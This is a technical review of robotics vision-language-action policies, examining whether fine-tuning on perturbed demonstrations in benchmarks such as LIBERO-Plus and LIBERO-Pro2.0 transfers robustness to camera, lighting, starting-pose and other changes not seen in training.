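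The starting policy was probably OpenVLA-OFT_m. The preprint's results table uses it as the baseline for every gain. The preprint also describes its weights as official, so the description of the starting weights could refer to them. The weights that Kim and colleagues trained for OpenVLA-OFT are four separate models, one for each suite, whereas OpenVLA-OFT+ is a single model that handles all four. A single fine-tuning run can't start from four models, though it could have started from one of them, such as the one for LIBERO-Spatial. In that case, neither column in the table shows the starting policy. In the preprint's list of model addresses, the entry for OpenVLA-OFT_m has a name ending in "libero-spatial". The name is probably truncated, since a policy trained on that suite alone would be unlikely to succeed on 77.1% of the perturbed LIBERO-Object instances, as OpenVLA-OFT_m did.

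If OpenVLA-OFT_m was the starting point, 0.8 is the right ratio for the gain over the starting policy, but it is weak evidence of transfer.

The ratio compares gains in percentage points, but some families had much more room to improve than others. OpenVLA-OFT_m already succeeded on more than 90% of the lighting and background instances, so neither family could gain ten points. It failed on 78.3% of the starting-pose instances. Comparing the share of failures eliminated in each family removes the advantage this gives starting poses.

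| Family | Failures of OpenVLA-OFT_m, % | Failures of OpenVLA-OFT+, % | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 44.4 | 7.2 | 84% |
| Sensor noise | 21.4 | 10.7 | 50% |
| Background | 9.0 | 6.1 | 32% |
| Lighting | 7.3 | 5.1 | 30% |
| Object layout | 31.3 | 22.4 | 28% |
| Language | 19.0 | 14.2 | 25% |
| Robot initial state | 78.3 | 69.7 | 11% |

Failures fell by 42% on average in the six trained families and by 11% in the held-out family, a held-out-to-trained ratio of about 0.26. Percentage points are more useful for knowing how often the robot will succeed, while the share of failures removed is a better guide to how much the policy learned about each problem.

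The other reason is that starting-pose scores vary widely even among policies trained without any perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT beats OpenVLA-OFT_m by 10.2 points on this family, more than the 8.6 points gained from fine-tuning, though the two differ only in whether they trained on the suites separately or together. OpenVLA-OFT+ also ranks only sixth of the eleven policies on starting poses. UniVLA, which first learns a vocabulary of actions from video, leads with 46.2%, also without perturbed training data. The gain from fine-tuning may therefore be a recovery from an unusually low baseline.

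### Moved target objects

The object-layout family contains a second test of transfer, because the training data include its added objects but not its moved targets.

Fei and colleagues report a single score of 77.6% for OpenVLA-OFT+ on the whole family, combining trained and held-out changes. If half the instances have a moved target and the policy gained nothing on them, it must have gained about 18 points on the distractors to reach the average gain of 8.9. This is possible, but the distractors may not have left that much room for improvement. In the paper's first analysis, several policies lost only a little success when distractors appeared and much more when the target moved. One of these was RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning. If OpenVLA-OFT_m behaves similarly, some of the gain probably came from moved targets. That would be better evidence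 of transfer than anything in the starting-pose results, since the policy would have learned to look for the object instead of going to where it usually is.

Anyone could check this without training another model, because the developers released the weights of OpenVLA-OFT+ and the benchmark's files mark the instances with added objects by a suffix in their names. Scoring the two kinds of instances separately would take 1,525 rollouts per policy.

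### The claim about unseen variation

Fei and colleagues conclude that their training set "substantially enhances model robustness to a wide range of unseen environmental variations". This is correct in the sense that the policy had not seen the test's exact camera positions, textures or wordings, and it handled most of them well. Memorising individual images couldn't produce its camera score of 92.8%, because the tested positions were missing from the training data.

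A reader who has just learned that these policies fail under modest changes will probably take "unseen" to mean more than new settings of familiar changes. For the families in the training data, the experiment shows that the policy can interpolate between nearby settings on tasks it has practised. Most of the wide variation is in the values of parameters that the training data also varied. Starting pose is the only family that was entirely unseen, and the result there is ambiguous at best. The paper would have given good support to the narrower claim that replayed demonstrations can cheaply fix a policy's weakness to a known visual change, without new human data. That is useful to anyone who knows what will change in their workplace.

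The CVPR version adds an experiment in which a real robot had to pick up cookies. Fei and colleagues report success on 66.7% of attempts in the original setting, 26.7% with a moved camera or a new background, and 40.0% with a new starting pose. They don't say which policy they used or compare a perturbation-trained policy with an ordinary one. The success rates at each difficulty level are all multiples of 20%, which suggests about five attempts per level and fifteen per perturbation. At that size, the standard error of each average is about 12 points. The experiment shows that perturbations cause failures on real hardware too, but it doesn't test whether training in simulation prevents them.

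### The missing matched control

Fei and colleagues report no matched control, so nobody can separate the effect of the perturbed scenes from the effect of 100,000 more training steps.

More ordinary training probably doesn't explain the 37-point gain on cameras, since OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA-OFT_m are within a point of each other on that family despite their different training. The gain on sensor noise is also several times larger than the gap between the two baselines. Ordinary training is harder to rule out as the cause of the smaller gains. On object layout, the baselines differ by 5.5 points, and fine-tuning gained 8.9 points over one and 3.4 over the other. On lighting and background, the gap between the baselines is about as large as the gains.

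The control matters most for starting poses. If 100,000 more steps on ordinary demonstrations had raised OpenVLA-OFT_m from 21.7% to about 32%, the level of OpenVLA-OFT, the apparent ratio of 0.8 for the held-out family would come entirely from extra training and not from the perturbations. The gain would be due to the perturbations if the control had stayed at 21.7%.

A good control for this experiment would replay the same recorded motions in unchanged scenes, with the same filtering and number of steps, so that the two runs differed only in the appearance of the scenes and the wording of the instructions. Replay adds no new motions in either run, so the experiment is a limited test of families that require a different motion. A failure to improve on starting poses might only show that copying the same 2,000 motions ten times cannot produce wider robustness, not that perturbation training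 in general cannot.

### The removal of easy instances

The baselines may also be at a disadvantage because Fei and colleagues removed the candidate instances that existing policies solved easily. This filtering and a further balancing step removed about 28% of the 14,000 candidates. OpenVLA-OFT+ did not exist yet, so it was not used in the selection.

Using baseline failures to select instances can bias the comparison in two ways. If the baselines' final scores reuse the rollouts from the selection, those scores will tend to be too low, because an instance was more likely to stay in the benchmark if a baseline happened to fail on it. Running the baselines again would remove this bias. The selection also favours instances that are hard for these particular policies, and rerunning the baselines would not change that. A new policy that is equally good overall but fails on different instances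 would score higher.

The preprint does not say whether the baselines were run again. Removing instances that most policies solved should lower the average score. On camera viewpoints and starting poses, all ten baseline policies scored lower on the final benchmark than in the first analysis. But on lighting and backgrounds, all ten scored higher, with WorldVLA going from 29.4% to 43.7% on lighting. The final scores therefore can't simply be the first scores with the easy instances deleted. Perhaps the balancing step also removed hard instances, or perhaps the two sets of scores come from different rollouts or different instances.

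The bias probably differs in size between families. Between the first analysis and the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT_m dropped only from 57.9% to 55.6% on cameras, so selection can explain very little of a 37-point gain. On starting poses it dropped 8.9 points, from 30.6% to 21.7%. That was the largest drop of any baseline in that family, and slightly more than the 8.6 points by which OpenVLA-OFT+ later beat it. Nobody ran OpenVLA-OFT+ on the discarded instances, so it is unknown how much of the apparent transfer would remain on the full set of candidates.

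## Experiments that keep some tasks, wordings or conditions out of training

Unlike Fei and colleagues, several teams in 2025 and 2026 set out to measure transfer by keeping part of the test out of training. Some held back only particular settings of a change the policy had trained on, others held back wordings or tasks, and a few held back whole kinds of change. The evidence gets weaker the more the held-out part differs from the training data. Training on a change clearly helps with new settings of it, but the tests on new kinds of change are small or mix several changes together.

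### New settings of a practised change

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, trained policies to handle an object that moves while the robot is reaching for it, which LIBERO-Plus doesn't cover. In simulation, they let the gripper get close to the target, shifted the target by 2 to 20 cm in each horizontal direction, turned it by a random angle and had a motion planner compute a new approach. They did this up to three times per demonstration, so their data contain corrections, which replayed recordings never do.

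In tests, a real humanoid robot had to move an object, such as a red plug, from a deep bin to a neighbouring one while a person shifted the object by hand. The main comparison was between two versions of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, each trained on 35 real demonstrations plus simulated ones. The version trained with stationary simulated targets succeeded on the first attempt in 25% of trials (5 of 20), and the version trained with moving targets in 60% (12 of 20). If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twenty. The difference in how often the gripper reached the object is clearer, at 6 trials against 16.

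The version with still targets is close to a matched control, and the test took place outside the simulator. Training on a simulated disturbance carried over to a real one, but both were the same kind of disturbance on the same task. The result therefore supports training for a known problem and doesn't show whether such training helps with unknown ones.

*RoboAug* (2026) trained ACT, a small imitation-learning network rather than a VLA, on the LIBERO-Object demonstrations, with altered scenes generated by its own method. It then tested the policy on LIBERO-Plus's changes of background, lighting and added objects. Average success rose from 79.8% without the augmentation to 93.3% with it. Because the altered scenes did not come from LIBERO-Plus's pipeline, the policy could not have gained by practising on that benchmark's particular textures or lamps. The test left out moved cameras and new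 starting poses, the two kinds of change where Fei and colleagues found current policies weakest.

Two unrelated papers from late 2025 are both called RobustVLA. The November paper, *RobustVLA* (2025), uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from the outcomes of its attempts in a simulator, with noise added to the images and actions. The evaluation used 50 held-out test contexts per task, which held out settings but not kinds of disturbance.

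*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of training sets. Its benchmark has 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task in tidy scenes and 100 in scenes where 6 to 15 extra objects get in the robot's way. Li, Eret and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, the successor of π0, on different mixtures of the tidy and cluttered demonstrations and tested each version on 12 tasks of medium difficulty.

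| Training data | Demonstrations | Success in tidy scenes, % | Success in cluttered scenes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy only | 8,000 | 71.2 | 23.8 |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| Half and half | 8,000 | 77.9 | 50.2 |
| Everything | 16,000 | 78.7 | 51.3 |

Training on clutter raised success in clutter by about 32 points over a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from tidy scenes only. It lowered success in tidy scenes by 4.5 points, but that drop could be chance, since each score comes from 240 rollouts and has a standard error of about 3 points. Doubling the data while keeping the mixture the same added about one point, so the content of the demonstrations mattered far more than their number.

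The test scenes had as many obstacles as the training scenes, drawn from the same kinds of objects. Li and colleagues also tested the policies with obstacles they had never seen in training. None of these changes lowered the success of π0.5, trained on the full data, by as much as one point, so its tolerance of clutter extends at least to unfamiliar obstacles.

### Harder wordings than the training set contained

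RoboPRO also separates training from test by the difficulty of the instructions. Each task has 20 simple paraphrases for training, which swap in synonyms for the action, the object or the destination. The test uses 50 other instructions per task, ten of each of five harder kinds:

- irrelevant background, such as the time of day
- mentions of other objects in the scene
- indirect names, such as "the baked item" for bread
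- a preamble from which the robot has to infer the action
- chatty or polite phrasing

A language model wrote all of these, and people checked them. For example, the instruction to put the apple on the plate becomes a request to look at both fruits, put the red one on the plate and leave the banana alone.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three VLAs on the full data and tested them on the same 12 tasks, averaging over tidy and cluttered scenes.

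| Success rate, % | No perturbation | New objects, obstacles and textures | Lighting, blur and image shake | Harder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 41 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| π0 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 65 | 69 | 58 |

Harder wording lowered the success rates of all three policies by 6 to 8 points. The drop for π0.5 is about three standard errors if each test used 480 rollouts. Each of the five kinds of rewording lowered π0.5's score. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to instructions that no longer name the action or the object, so the policy picks the wrong thing in a crowded scene. Collision rates also rose by up to 5 points.

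These drops measure the loss that remained after training on paraphrases. They don't show whether the paraphrases helped, because Li and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on a single wording per task. That policy might have lost 20 points, which would mean the paraphrases prevented most of the loss, or the same 7, which would mean they made no difference. The same doubt applies to OpenVLA-OFT+'s results on LIBERO-Goal.

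The new textures and objects came from a held-out pool, including 1,000 textures per type of furniture, and they barely affected any of the policies. We can learn little about transfer from them, because a transfer ratio needs a loss that training could recover, and there was almost none. The visual changes were also mild. The blur has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1 to 10 in LIBERO-Plus, and the image shifts by at most five pixels. Small gains under these changes, such as 5 points for π0.5 with a shaking image, are probably at least partly noise, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

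### Practised changes on other tasks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger successor to LIBERO-PRO, divides the 40 LIBERO tasks into 32 for training and 8 for evaluation, with two evaluation tasks from each suite. Of its 42 types of perturbation, 22 are present from the start, such as a raised plate or a displaced camera. The other 20 happen during the attempt, such as the plate moving after the robot has grasped the bowl. After the developers removed impossible combinations, 1,313 perturbed training instances and 335 evaluation instances remained.

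The benchmark also comes with 39,390 training trajectories from π0.5, human demonstrators, and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike LIBERO-Plus's replayed recordings, these trajectories can contain new motions, so they can teach a robot to go around an obstacle.

The transfer experiment used five perturbation families, each in two versions, one set before the attempt and one introduced during it. For each of the ten versions, the experimenters took ten demonstrations of each of eight training tasks, for a total of 800 perturbed trajectories. They added 800 ordinary demonstrations, 20 from each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. They then fine-tuned π0.5 in a single pass over the mixture with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and tested it on the perturbed evaluation tasks.

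| Family | π0.5 before, % | π0.5 after, % | Gain, points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | 61.9 | 68.8 | +6.9 | 18% |
| Plate or basket moved | 71.0 | 73.2 | +2.1 | 7% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 | +76.5 | 95% |
| Camera displaced | 8.1 | 20.8 | +12.7 | 14% |
| Arm displaced | 78.7 | 91.7 | +12.9 | 61% |
| **Average** | **47.9** | **70.1** | **+22.2** | **43%** |

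Path obstacles account for 69% of the total gain. Without them, the average would have risen 8.7 points, from 54.9% to 63.6%. Scores elsewhere in the paper suggest about 30 rollouts per task. If the transfer experiment used the same number, the gain for a moved plate is within sampling error, and the gain for a moved target is a little over two standard errors.

The obstacle result is still impressive. None of the five existing policies in this comparison reached 20%, while π0.5 reached 96.3% after fine-tuning on only 160 demonstrations with obstacles, from other tasks. Ordinary LIBERO demonstrations don't require detours, so the fine-tuning probably taught one missing skill that works on many tasks. A simpler explanation is that the policy learned to lift everything higher, which would clear any obstacle of familiar size without the policy detecting it. Testing taller obstacles, or checking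 whether the arm still takes the high route when the path is free, would distinguish these explanations.

The policy knew the evaluation tasks that the paper calls "unseen". π0.5 already succeeded on 93.3% of unperturbed attempts at them, and 160 of the 800 ordinary demonstrations came from them. Only the perturbed versions of these tasks were kept out of training, so the experiment tests whether tolerance of a change carries over from one task to another. All five perturbation families were in the training data. Scoring the same fine-tuned model on the benchmark's 32 other perturbation types would have given a transfer ratio.

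The experiment has no matched control either. The other policies in the comparison averaged between 28.0% and 46.7%, but they got none of this extra training, so the gap can't be attributed to the perturbations alone. Even the comparison with π0.5 before fine-tuning combines the effect of the perturbations with that of 800 additional ordinary demonstrations. After fine-tuning, π0.5 did better with an obstacle in the way than it had without any perturbation before fine-tuning, so its ordinary skill may have improved too.

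*LIBERO-Pro2.0* attributes the differences between families to "perturbation semantics". It argues that robustness transfers well when the perturbation leaves the task's constraints stable, as with a moved plate or a displaced arm, and poorly when the policy has to relearn how its camera image relates to its movements. As evidence, it gives final scores of 73.2% and 91.7% for the first two families and 20.8% for the camera.

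Those scores mostly reflect π0.5's starting performance. The moved plate, which the paper counts as a success for transfer, has the smallest gain of the five families. The camera gain is almost the same as the arm gain in percentage points, and measured by the share of failures removed, it falls between the gains for the moved plate and the moved target. The arm and obstacle results fit the explanation, but the plate result is evidence against it.

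A simpler possible cause of the camera score is too little camera data. π0.5 averaged 8.1% on the camera tests but scored 16.3% when the camera moved during the attempt, so it almost never succeeded when the camera was displaced from the start. Its fine-tuning included only 160 trajectories with a camera change. OpenVLA-OFT+ had 25 times as many and did well with moved cameras, but was tested with them only on tasks it had practised that way. These two experiments can't show whether the number of examples or the change of task made the difference. Repeating the LIBERO-Pro2.0 experiment with ten times as many camera trajectories would help separate the two. Cosmos Policy, which builds on video prediction, scored 57.1% on the same camera tests without this fine-tuning, so the 160 trajectories did not make up for π0.5's weakness.

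### Kinds of change missing from training

*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) comes closest to a held-out-family test. It fine-tunes VLAs by reinforcement learning on 240 LIBERO-Plus variants per suite, drawn from object layout and background textures, along with the ten original tasks. The other five LIBERO-Plus families (cameras, starting poses, wording, lighting and sensor noise) appear only in the test, so the transfer ratio can be calculated directly from the gains on the trained and held-out families. Reinforcement learning also removes one limit of replayed data, since the policy can discover motions that no demonstration contains. However, the tasks are the same in training and test, and because the training variants come from the benchmark, the score on the two trained families could include cases that the policy practised.

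In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for π0.5 in three ways. They edited wrist-camera images to add an extra object away from the gripper's path, wrote more detailed instructions, and added recordings of random movements and failed grasps, labelled with what the arm actually did. A real two-armed robot then had to put a named object into a named container. They tested each policy once on the same 50 arrangements. The arrangements were new, but the objects came from the same pool of 100 used in training.

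Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 42% of the arrangements (21 attempts) and the full method on 84% (42 attempts), a gap too large to be explained by chance. The comparison also includes controls of a kind that the LIBERO-Plus experiment lacked. With the same number of training steps, twice as many ordinary demonstrations gave 48%, and generic image noise and cropping gave 44%. The effect of each individual change is less certain. Adding only the edited pictures gave 52%, five more successes than ordinary fine-tuning, but the 95% intervals extend about 14 points on either side.

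Two separate probes, each with 50 trials per policy, come closer to measuring transfer. The first tests whether an object near the wrist camera draws the robot away from its target. The second tests whether the arm still lifts after the gripper closes on nothing.

| Change to the training data | Diverted by the nearby object, % | Lifts an empty gripper, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 82 |
| Extra objects in wrist pictures | 36 | 80 |
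| More detailed instructions | 62 | 78 |
| Random and failed movements | 64 | 44 |
| All three | 20 | 24 |

Extra objects in the pictures reduced the first failure by 32 points and the second by only 2. Random and failed movements reduced the second by 38 points and the first by only 4. Treating each probe as the held-out family for the other probe's training gives transfer ratios of about 0.06 and 0.11. With so few trials, the true ratios could be as high as about 0.6, but values near 1 are unlikely. The two failures have little in common, so this is a demanding test of transfer.

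A policy can also pass a probe for the wrong reason. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist cameras, the nearby object diverted the policy in only 12% of trials, the best result of any version, but its success rate on the 50 ordinary arrangements fell to 26%.

Liu and colleagues also ran a broader test in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. They trained only on tidy scenes and tested on scenes with random textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and instruction wordings. The full method scored 58.2%, against 46.0% for ordinary π0.5. They took the π0.5 score from another group's paper, so part of the 12-point gap may come from a different training procedure. Versions of the method that each leave out one change give a fairer comparison, because they were all trained in the same way. Leaving out the edited wrist pictures lowered the score to 49.8%, a much bigger loss than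 leaving out either of the other changes.

This gain may not show transfer to new conditions, because clutter in the test closely resembles the extra objects in the edited pictures. It could come entirely from clutter, with no improvement under new lighting or a higher table. Reporting the five changes separately would settle this. For comparison, π0.5 scored 76.8% on the randomized scenes in the other group's paper when its training included the benchmark's own randomized demonstrations. Training on the test's own kinds of change still helped much more than training on related ones.

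*RobustVLA* (October 2025) gives more optimistic evidence. It reports a 14.0% average improvement over π0 across 17 perturbations of images, instructions, actions and the environment. Its comparison with reduced versions of the method measures transfer, which that average does not. One part of the training targets disturbed inputs and another targets disturbed actions. Without the second part, the policy still became more robust to two kinds of action disturbance, uniform noise and a constant bias. The paper also reports improvement under external forces, which the training did not include. These are a real held-out family, since pushing on the arm has little to do with noise in an image.

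In the same paper, domain randomization, which worked so well for Tobin and colleagues, helped with some image noise but failed under most changes to the environment and the instructions. The experimenters think the policy probably overfitted to a few easy perturbations. Their own method chooses which perturbations to train on using a rule that balances exploration against known difficulty, and removing the rule lowered performance by 7.3%. Training on many perturbations may therefore not be enough if the easy ones dominate what the policy learns.

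None of these teams took a policy trained on one benchmark's perturbations and tested it, without further fine-tuning, on tasks and perturbations from another. LIBERO-Pro2.0's leaderboard, which includes OpenVLA-OFT+, comes closest to such a test.

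## What leaderboards show about policies trained on perturbed data

### OpenVLA-OFT+ on a benchmark that others designed

LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested 17 policies using their released weights, without further training. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT+, had been fine-tuned by Fei and colleagues on LIBERO-Plus's perturbed demonstrations, so it faced perturbations that other people had designed. The test was still fairly easy for it in one respect, because the eight test tasks come from the same 40 LIBERO tasks as its training data.

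The table below sets the scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* beside the LIBERO-Plus totals.

| Success rate, % | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT_m | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, total | 69.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, no perturbation | 97.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the attempt | 58.9 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the attempt | 64.6 | 64.3 | 63.8 |

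OpenVLA-OFT+'s lead of 11.6 points over OpenVLA-OFT_m on LIBERO-Plus disappeared on these tasks. If each task had 30 rollouts per perturbation, as the scores suggest, OpenVLA-OFT+ had 3 fewer successes than OpenVLA-OFT_m in 5,220 attempts with a change made before the attempt, and 22 fewer in about 4,800 attempts with a change made during it. The standard error of each difference is at most about one point, so chance could hide a two-point gain on these tasks but not an eleven-point gain.

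The leaderboard also lists how far each policy falls from its unperturbed score, but that column is misleading here. Under changes made beforehand, OpenVLA-OFT+ drops 32.9 points and OpenVLA-OFT drops 38.2, which makes the perturbation-trained policy look more robust even though both succeed about 59% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT+ drops less because its unperturbed score is five points lower. That lower score is probably the result of using one model for all four suites, since OpenVLA-OFT_m starts almost as low.

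### Changes similar to those in the training data

Most of LIBERO-Pro2.0's 42 kinds of perturbation are unlike anything OpenVLA-OFT+ trained on, but ten resemble families in its training data. The table gives the average of the four suite scores that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lists for each kind.

| Success rate, % | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT_m | OpenVLA-OFT+ | Change from OFT_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera offset from the start | 15.4 | 13.8 | 9.6 | −4.2 |
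| Camera moves during the attempt | 38.3 | 50.4 | 45.0 | −5.4 |
| Changed contrast or scene colours | 90.0 | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.8 |
| Light or exposure changes during the attempt | 94.2 | 95.8 | 94.2 | −1.7 |
| Noise, blur or compression | 94.2 | 95.4 | 91.7 | −3.8 |
| New table texture | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.8 | −2.5 |
| Reworded instruction | 94.6 | 92.1 | 90.0 | −2.1 |
| Instruction restated during the attempt | 95.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
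| Irrelevant clutter | 89.6 | 84.6 | 81.3 | −3.3 |
| Similar-looking objects added | 90.4 | 78.3 | 76.3 | −2.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT+ averaged 1.9 points below OpenVLA-OFT_m over these ten and about 0.3 points above it over the other 32. Both differences are so small that a transfer ratio computed from them would be meaningless.

The gains on LIBERO-Plus could still be real, because half of the ten perturbations caused essentially no drop in success for training to reverse. OpenVLA-OFT_m succeeds 92.5% of the time without any perturbation, and about as often with a new table texture, a noisy image or a reworded instruction. These kinds of perturbation are harder in LIBERO-Plus, partly because Fei and colleagues removed the instances that existing policies solved easily.

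Lighting is one of the few areas where perturbation training may have helped. One type of lighting change alters the contrast or colours of the scene, and in the published example it also dims the light to 0.64 of its normal strength. OpenVLA-OFT+ scored 5.8 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT_m under this type of change, with most of the gain in LIBERO-Long (88.3% against 73.3%). The gain is a little over two standard errors, which would not be unusual by chance for the largest of ten comparisons. When the light or exposure changed only for a moment during the attempt, all three versions scored at least 94%.

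### Why the camera gain disappeared

On LIBERO-Plus, training on perturbed data raised camera scores by 37.2 points. LIBERO-Pro2.0 shows no such gain, although its camera scores are well below the maximum. The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks change the camera in different ways.

LIBERO-Plus moves only the overview camera. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines its camera offset as a fixed change in a camera's position or orientation, or in the calibration between cameras, and notes that the affected cameras vary from case to case. Results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera suggest that the offset often affects the wrist image. This version did much worse than the standard model when the camera moved on LIBERO-Plus (16.8% against 59.7%), but much better under the camera offset on LIBERO-Pro2.0 (65.0% against 15.4%). Removing the wrist image could hardly help so much if only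 the overview camera had moved.

Other policies show much the same reversal. The LIBERO-Plus scores below are from Fei and colleagues, except those for π0.5, which are from *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Success with a changed camera, % | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Pro2.0, offset from the start |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 92.8 | 9.6 |
| π0-Fast | 65.1 | 3.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 15.4 |
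| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 55.6 | 13.8 |
| π0.5 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 58.8 |
| UniVLA | 1.8 | 43.3 |
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 20.0 |

The three policies that score lowest on one benchmark's camera perturbations score highest on the other's. Some of this could be because the benchmarks tested different trained versions of the same model. For example, the π0 tested in LIBERO-Pro2.0 succeeded on 63.8% of unperturbed attempts, while Shen and colleagues list 94.1% for π0 on LIBERO. But different versions are unlikely to reverse the whole order.

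The camera test on LIBERO-Pro2.0 is probably closer to a held-out family than its name suggests. OpenVLA-OFT+ learned to tolerate a moved overview camera, but that didn't help with another kind of disturbance. This is a limit on what it learned, but it doesn't contradict the result on LIBERO-Plus. Matching perturbation families across benchmarks by name can therefore be misleading.

The results don't establish whether OpenVLA-OFT+ copes with moved overview cameras by relying more on its wrist camera. It scored lower than OpenVLA-OFT_m on the camera offset, which is consistent with that explanation, but the gap was only 4.2 points and both policies scored close to zero. In another test, one camera stops delivering images for part of the attempt. In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeded in 18.3% of these attempts, against 70.0% for OpenVLA-OFT_m, which suggests that it depends more heavily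 on one camera. In LIBERO-Goal, however, OpenVLA-OFT+ did better, with 18.3% against 1.7%. Using these numbers as evidence would require knowing which camera failed in each task.

### Changes that the training data left out

OpenVLA-OFT+ had no training data for new starting poses of the arm, yet it beat OpenVLA-OFT_m by 8.6 points on them in LIBERO-Plus. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, its lead was only 0.4 points, both with a changed starting state (57.9% against 57.5%) and when the arm's joints shifted during the attempt (70.4% against 70.0%). This makes it less likely that the gain on LIBERO-Plus was real transfer.

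Neither OpenVLA-OFT+ nor π0.5 trained on perturbed starting poses, and π0.5 led by almost the same margin on both benchmarks when tested on them. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored 50.3% without any perturbed training data, 20 points more than OpenVLA-OFT+. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, it scored 79.2%, 21 points more.

The one sizeable exception to the absence of transfer came when the basket in LIBERO-Object stood in a different place from the start. OpenVLA-OFT+ then succeeded in 63.3% of attempts (38 successes) and OpenVLA-OFT_m in 6.7% (4 successes). When the basket moved during the attempt, the scores were 35.0% and 16.7%. LIBERO-Plus's training data cannot have taught this directly, because replayed motions would drop the object where the basket used to be. Perhaps training with more varied scenes taught the policy to locate the basket. However, the evidence comes from two tasks and one fine-tuned policy,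 and there was no similar gain when the object to be picked up was moved (45.0% against 47.1%).

### How much the other explanations can carry

Each suite contributes only two tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about results for individual perturbations. The small number of tasks explains the missing overall gain less well. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT+ beat OpenVLA-OFT_m on camera perturbations by at least 26 points in every suite, so it would be odd if the developers happened to pick eight tasks on which training with moved cameras does not help.

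The developers also warn that the tested policies may have encountered the eight tasks before. Earlier exposure should have helped OpenVLA-OFT+, which had been trained on perturbed versions of LIBERO's tasks.

All three versions fail under some perturbations. With a fixed delay or a changed control rate, all three scored zero, while LingBot-VA, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop, scored 86.7%. Of the 87 combinations of a suite and a perturbation that is set before the attempt, 15 left all three versions at 5% or less. These 15 narrow the gap between the versions' averages only slightly, since a gain of 11.6 points on the other 72 would still be a gain of 9.6 points overall.

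A better explanation is that OpenVLA-OFT+ was not trained for most of LIBERO-Pro2.0's perturbations. Many of them require a different motion, such as going around an obstacle or placing an object on a raised plate, and replayed demonstrations contain no such motions. The low score therefore shows that the gain did not spread to other kinds of change. It gives much less information about whether the gain holds for the trained kinds, because the benchmark's versions of those are either very easy or, for cameras, different from the ones used in training.

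OpenVLA-OFT+ also ranks much lower on LIBERO-Pro2.0 than on LIBERO-Plus. It has the highest LIBERO-Plus total of the eleven policies that Fei and colleagues compared, but on LIBERO-Pro2.0 it ranks eighth of 17 for changes made before the attempt and tenth for changes made during it. It beats π0.5 by 14.5 points on LIBERO-Plus and trails it by 7.5 and 10.0 points on the two parts of LIBERO-Pro2.0. The way each benchmark was built may explain some of this reversal. LIBERO-Pro2.0's developers checked every instance by running π0.5 on it, twice in each of six rounds of review, and corrected or removed the invalid ones. They were looking for impossible tasks, not hard ones, but a reviewer may more readily accept a task as possible after seeing π0.5 complete it, which would favor π0.5.

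Policies trained for robustness don't stand out elsewhere on the leaderboard either. The developers group two policies separately as robustness-oriented. RIPT-VLA scored 54.8% under changes made beforehand, 4.1 points less than OpenVLA-OFT, the model it started from. Anchor-Align scored 55.9%.

### Zero-shot and perturbation-trained scores on LIBERO-Plus

The second comparison tests different policies on the same benchmark. Shen and colleagues tested LoopVLA, a small VLA that passes its input through the same few layers several times, and Qwen3OFT, a plain comparison model that joins the open image-and-text model Qwen3-VL to the action output of OpenVLA-OFT. They trained both models on the four LIBERO suites together and ran them on LIBERO-Plus without further fine-tuning, so these scores are zero-shot. The table compares Qwen3OFT and two other policies from their results, including the small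 VLA called VLA-Adapter, with two versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Success rate, % | OpenVLA-OFT_m | Qwen3OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed training data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 45.6 | 53.0 | 76.6 | 92.8 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 69.3 | 53.2 | 37.4 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 77.6 |
| Robot initial state | 21.7 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
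| Language | 81.0 | 73.5 | 65.7 | 73.8 | 85.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 | 70.2 | 93.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 |
| **Total** | **67.9** | **68.8** | **65.0** | **60.4** | **79.5** |

OpenVLA-OFT+ has the highest score in the six perturbation families it trained on and the second lowest in the one it didn't. It leads Qwen3OFT by 10.7 points overall, about 7.5 of which come from the camera family. Outside that family, its lead is about four points. Qwen3OFT would be a better choice for a robot that often starts in unusual positions, despite its lower total.

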